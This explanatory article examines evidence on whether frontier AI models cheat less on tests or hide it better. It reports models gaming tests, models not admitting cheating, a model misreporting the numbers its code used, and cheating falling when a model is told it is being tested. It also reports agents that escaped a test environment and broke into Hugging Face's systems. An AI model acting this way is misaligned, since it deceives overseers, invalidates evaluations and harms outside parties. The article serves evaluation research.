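Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. The ranking doesn't by itself show that cheating has declined, because it compares these models with their rivals rather than with their own predecessors. The result is an average over only 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. The two Claude models' 4.1% could mean occasional cheating in many scenarios or constant cheating in one. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how clearly each one forbids the behaviour counted against a model. Deleting another team's file is harmful, but it is a different fault from faking a test result.

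In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. The same month, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

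### Whether models cheat less or hide it better

Low rates of detected cheating could mean that training has made models less likely to cheat, or that the remaining cheating is harder to detect. There is some evidence of a real decline. Earlier Claude models had read later versions of the code in SWE-bench, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not try to in Gui's experiment.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, compared two successive Claude models in an environment with a planted loophole. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. For better concealment to explain the whole difference, the checks would have had to miss about 40% of the newer model's cheating and none of the older one's. That is possible but seems unlikely.

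Models do sometimes conceal what they did, though. On a wider set of environments, peralice found that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated. The automatic grader flagged a few runs, and peralice at first thought the grader was wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported its work. It claimed to have used numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the difference affected what the code did.

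Detection also depends on how hard auditors look. Kouremetis mentions one earlier audit that found cheating in 0.3% of the records from a well-known set of hacking exercises, and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs, both far below Kouremetis's own figure of 37.1%. The models and methods differed, so better detection explains only part of the gap, but a low figure is hard to trust without knowing how the auditors searched.

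A model may also cheat less because it recognises that it is being tested. When peralice added one sentence to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Even a perfect judge could therefore report a low rate for a model that might cheat more in ordinary use.

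A more innocent explanation is possible, which is that the sentence made it clearer that cheating was unwanted. The result also comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the same post gives average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 over the wider set of environments. The two models have identical scores on the Gray Swan test, so how much a model cheats evidently depends a great deal on where it is measured.

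Training has probably made blatant cheating rarer in the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but by less than rates of 0.8% and 4.1% suggest. Planted loopholes that a program can check, such as those Efroni uses, reduce reliance on human inspectors and language-model judges, both of which can be unreliable. But they can't show how a model behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested. To find that out, developers would have to examine a sample of the models' ordinary work as closely as peralice examined the flagged runs.
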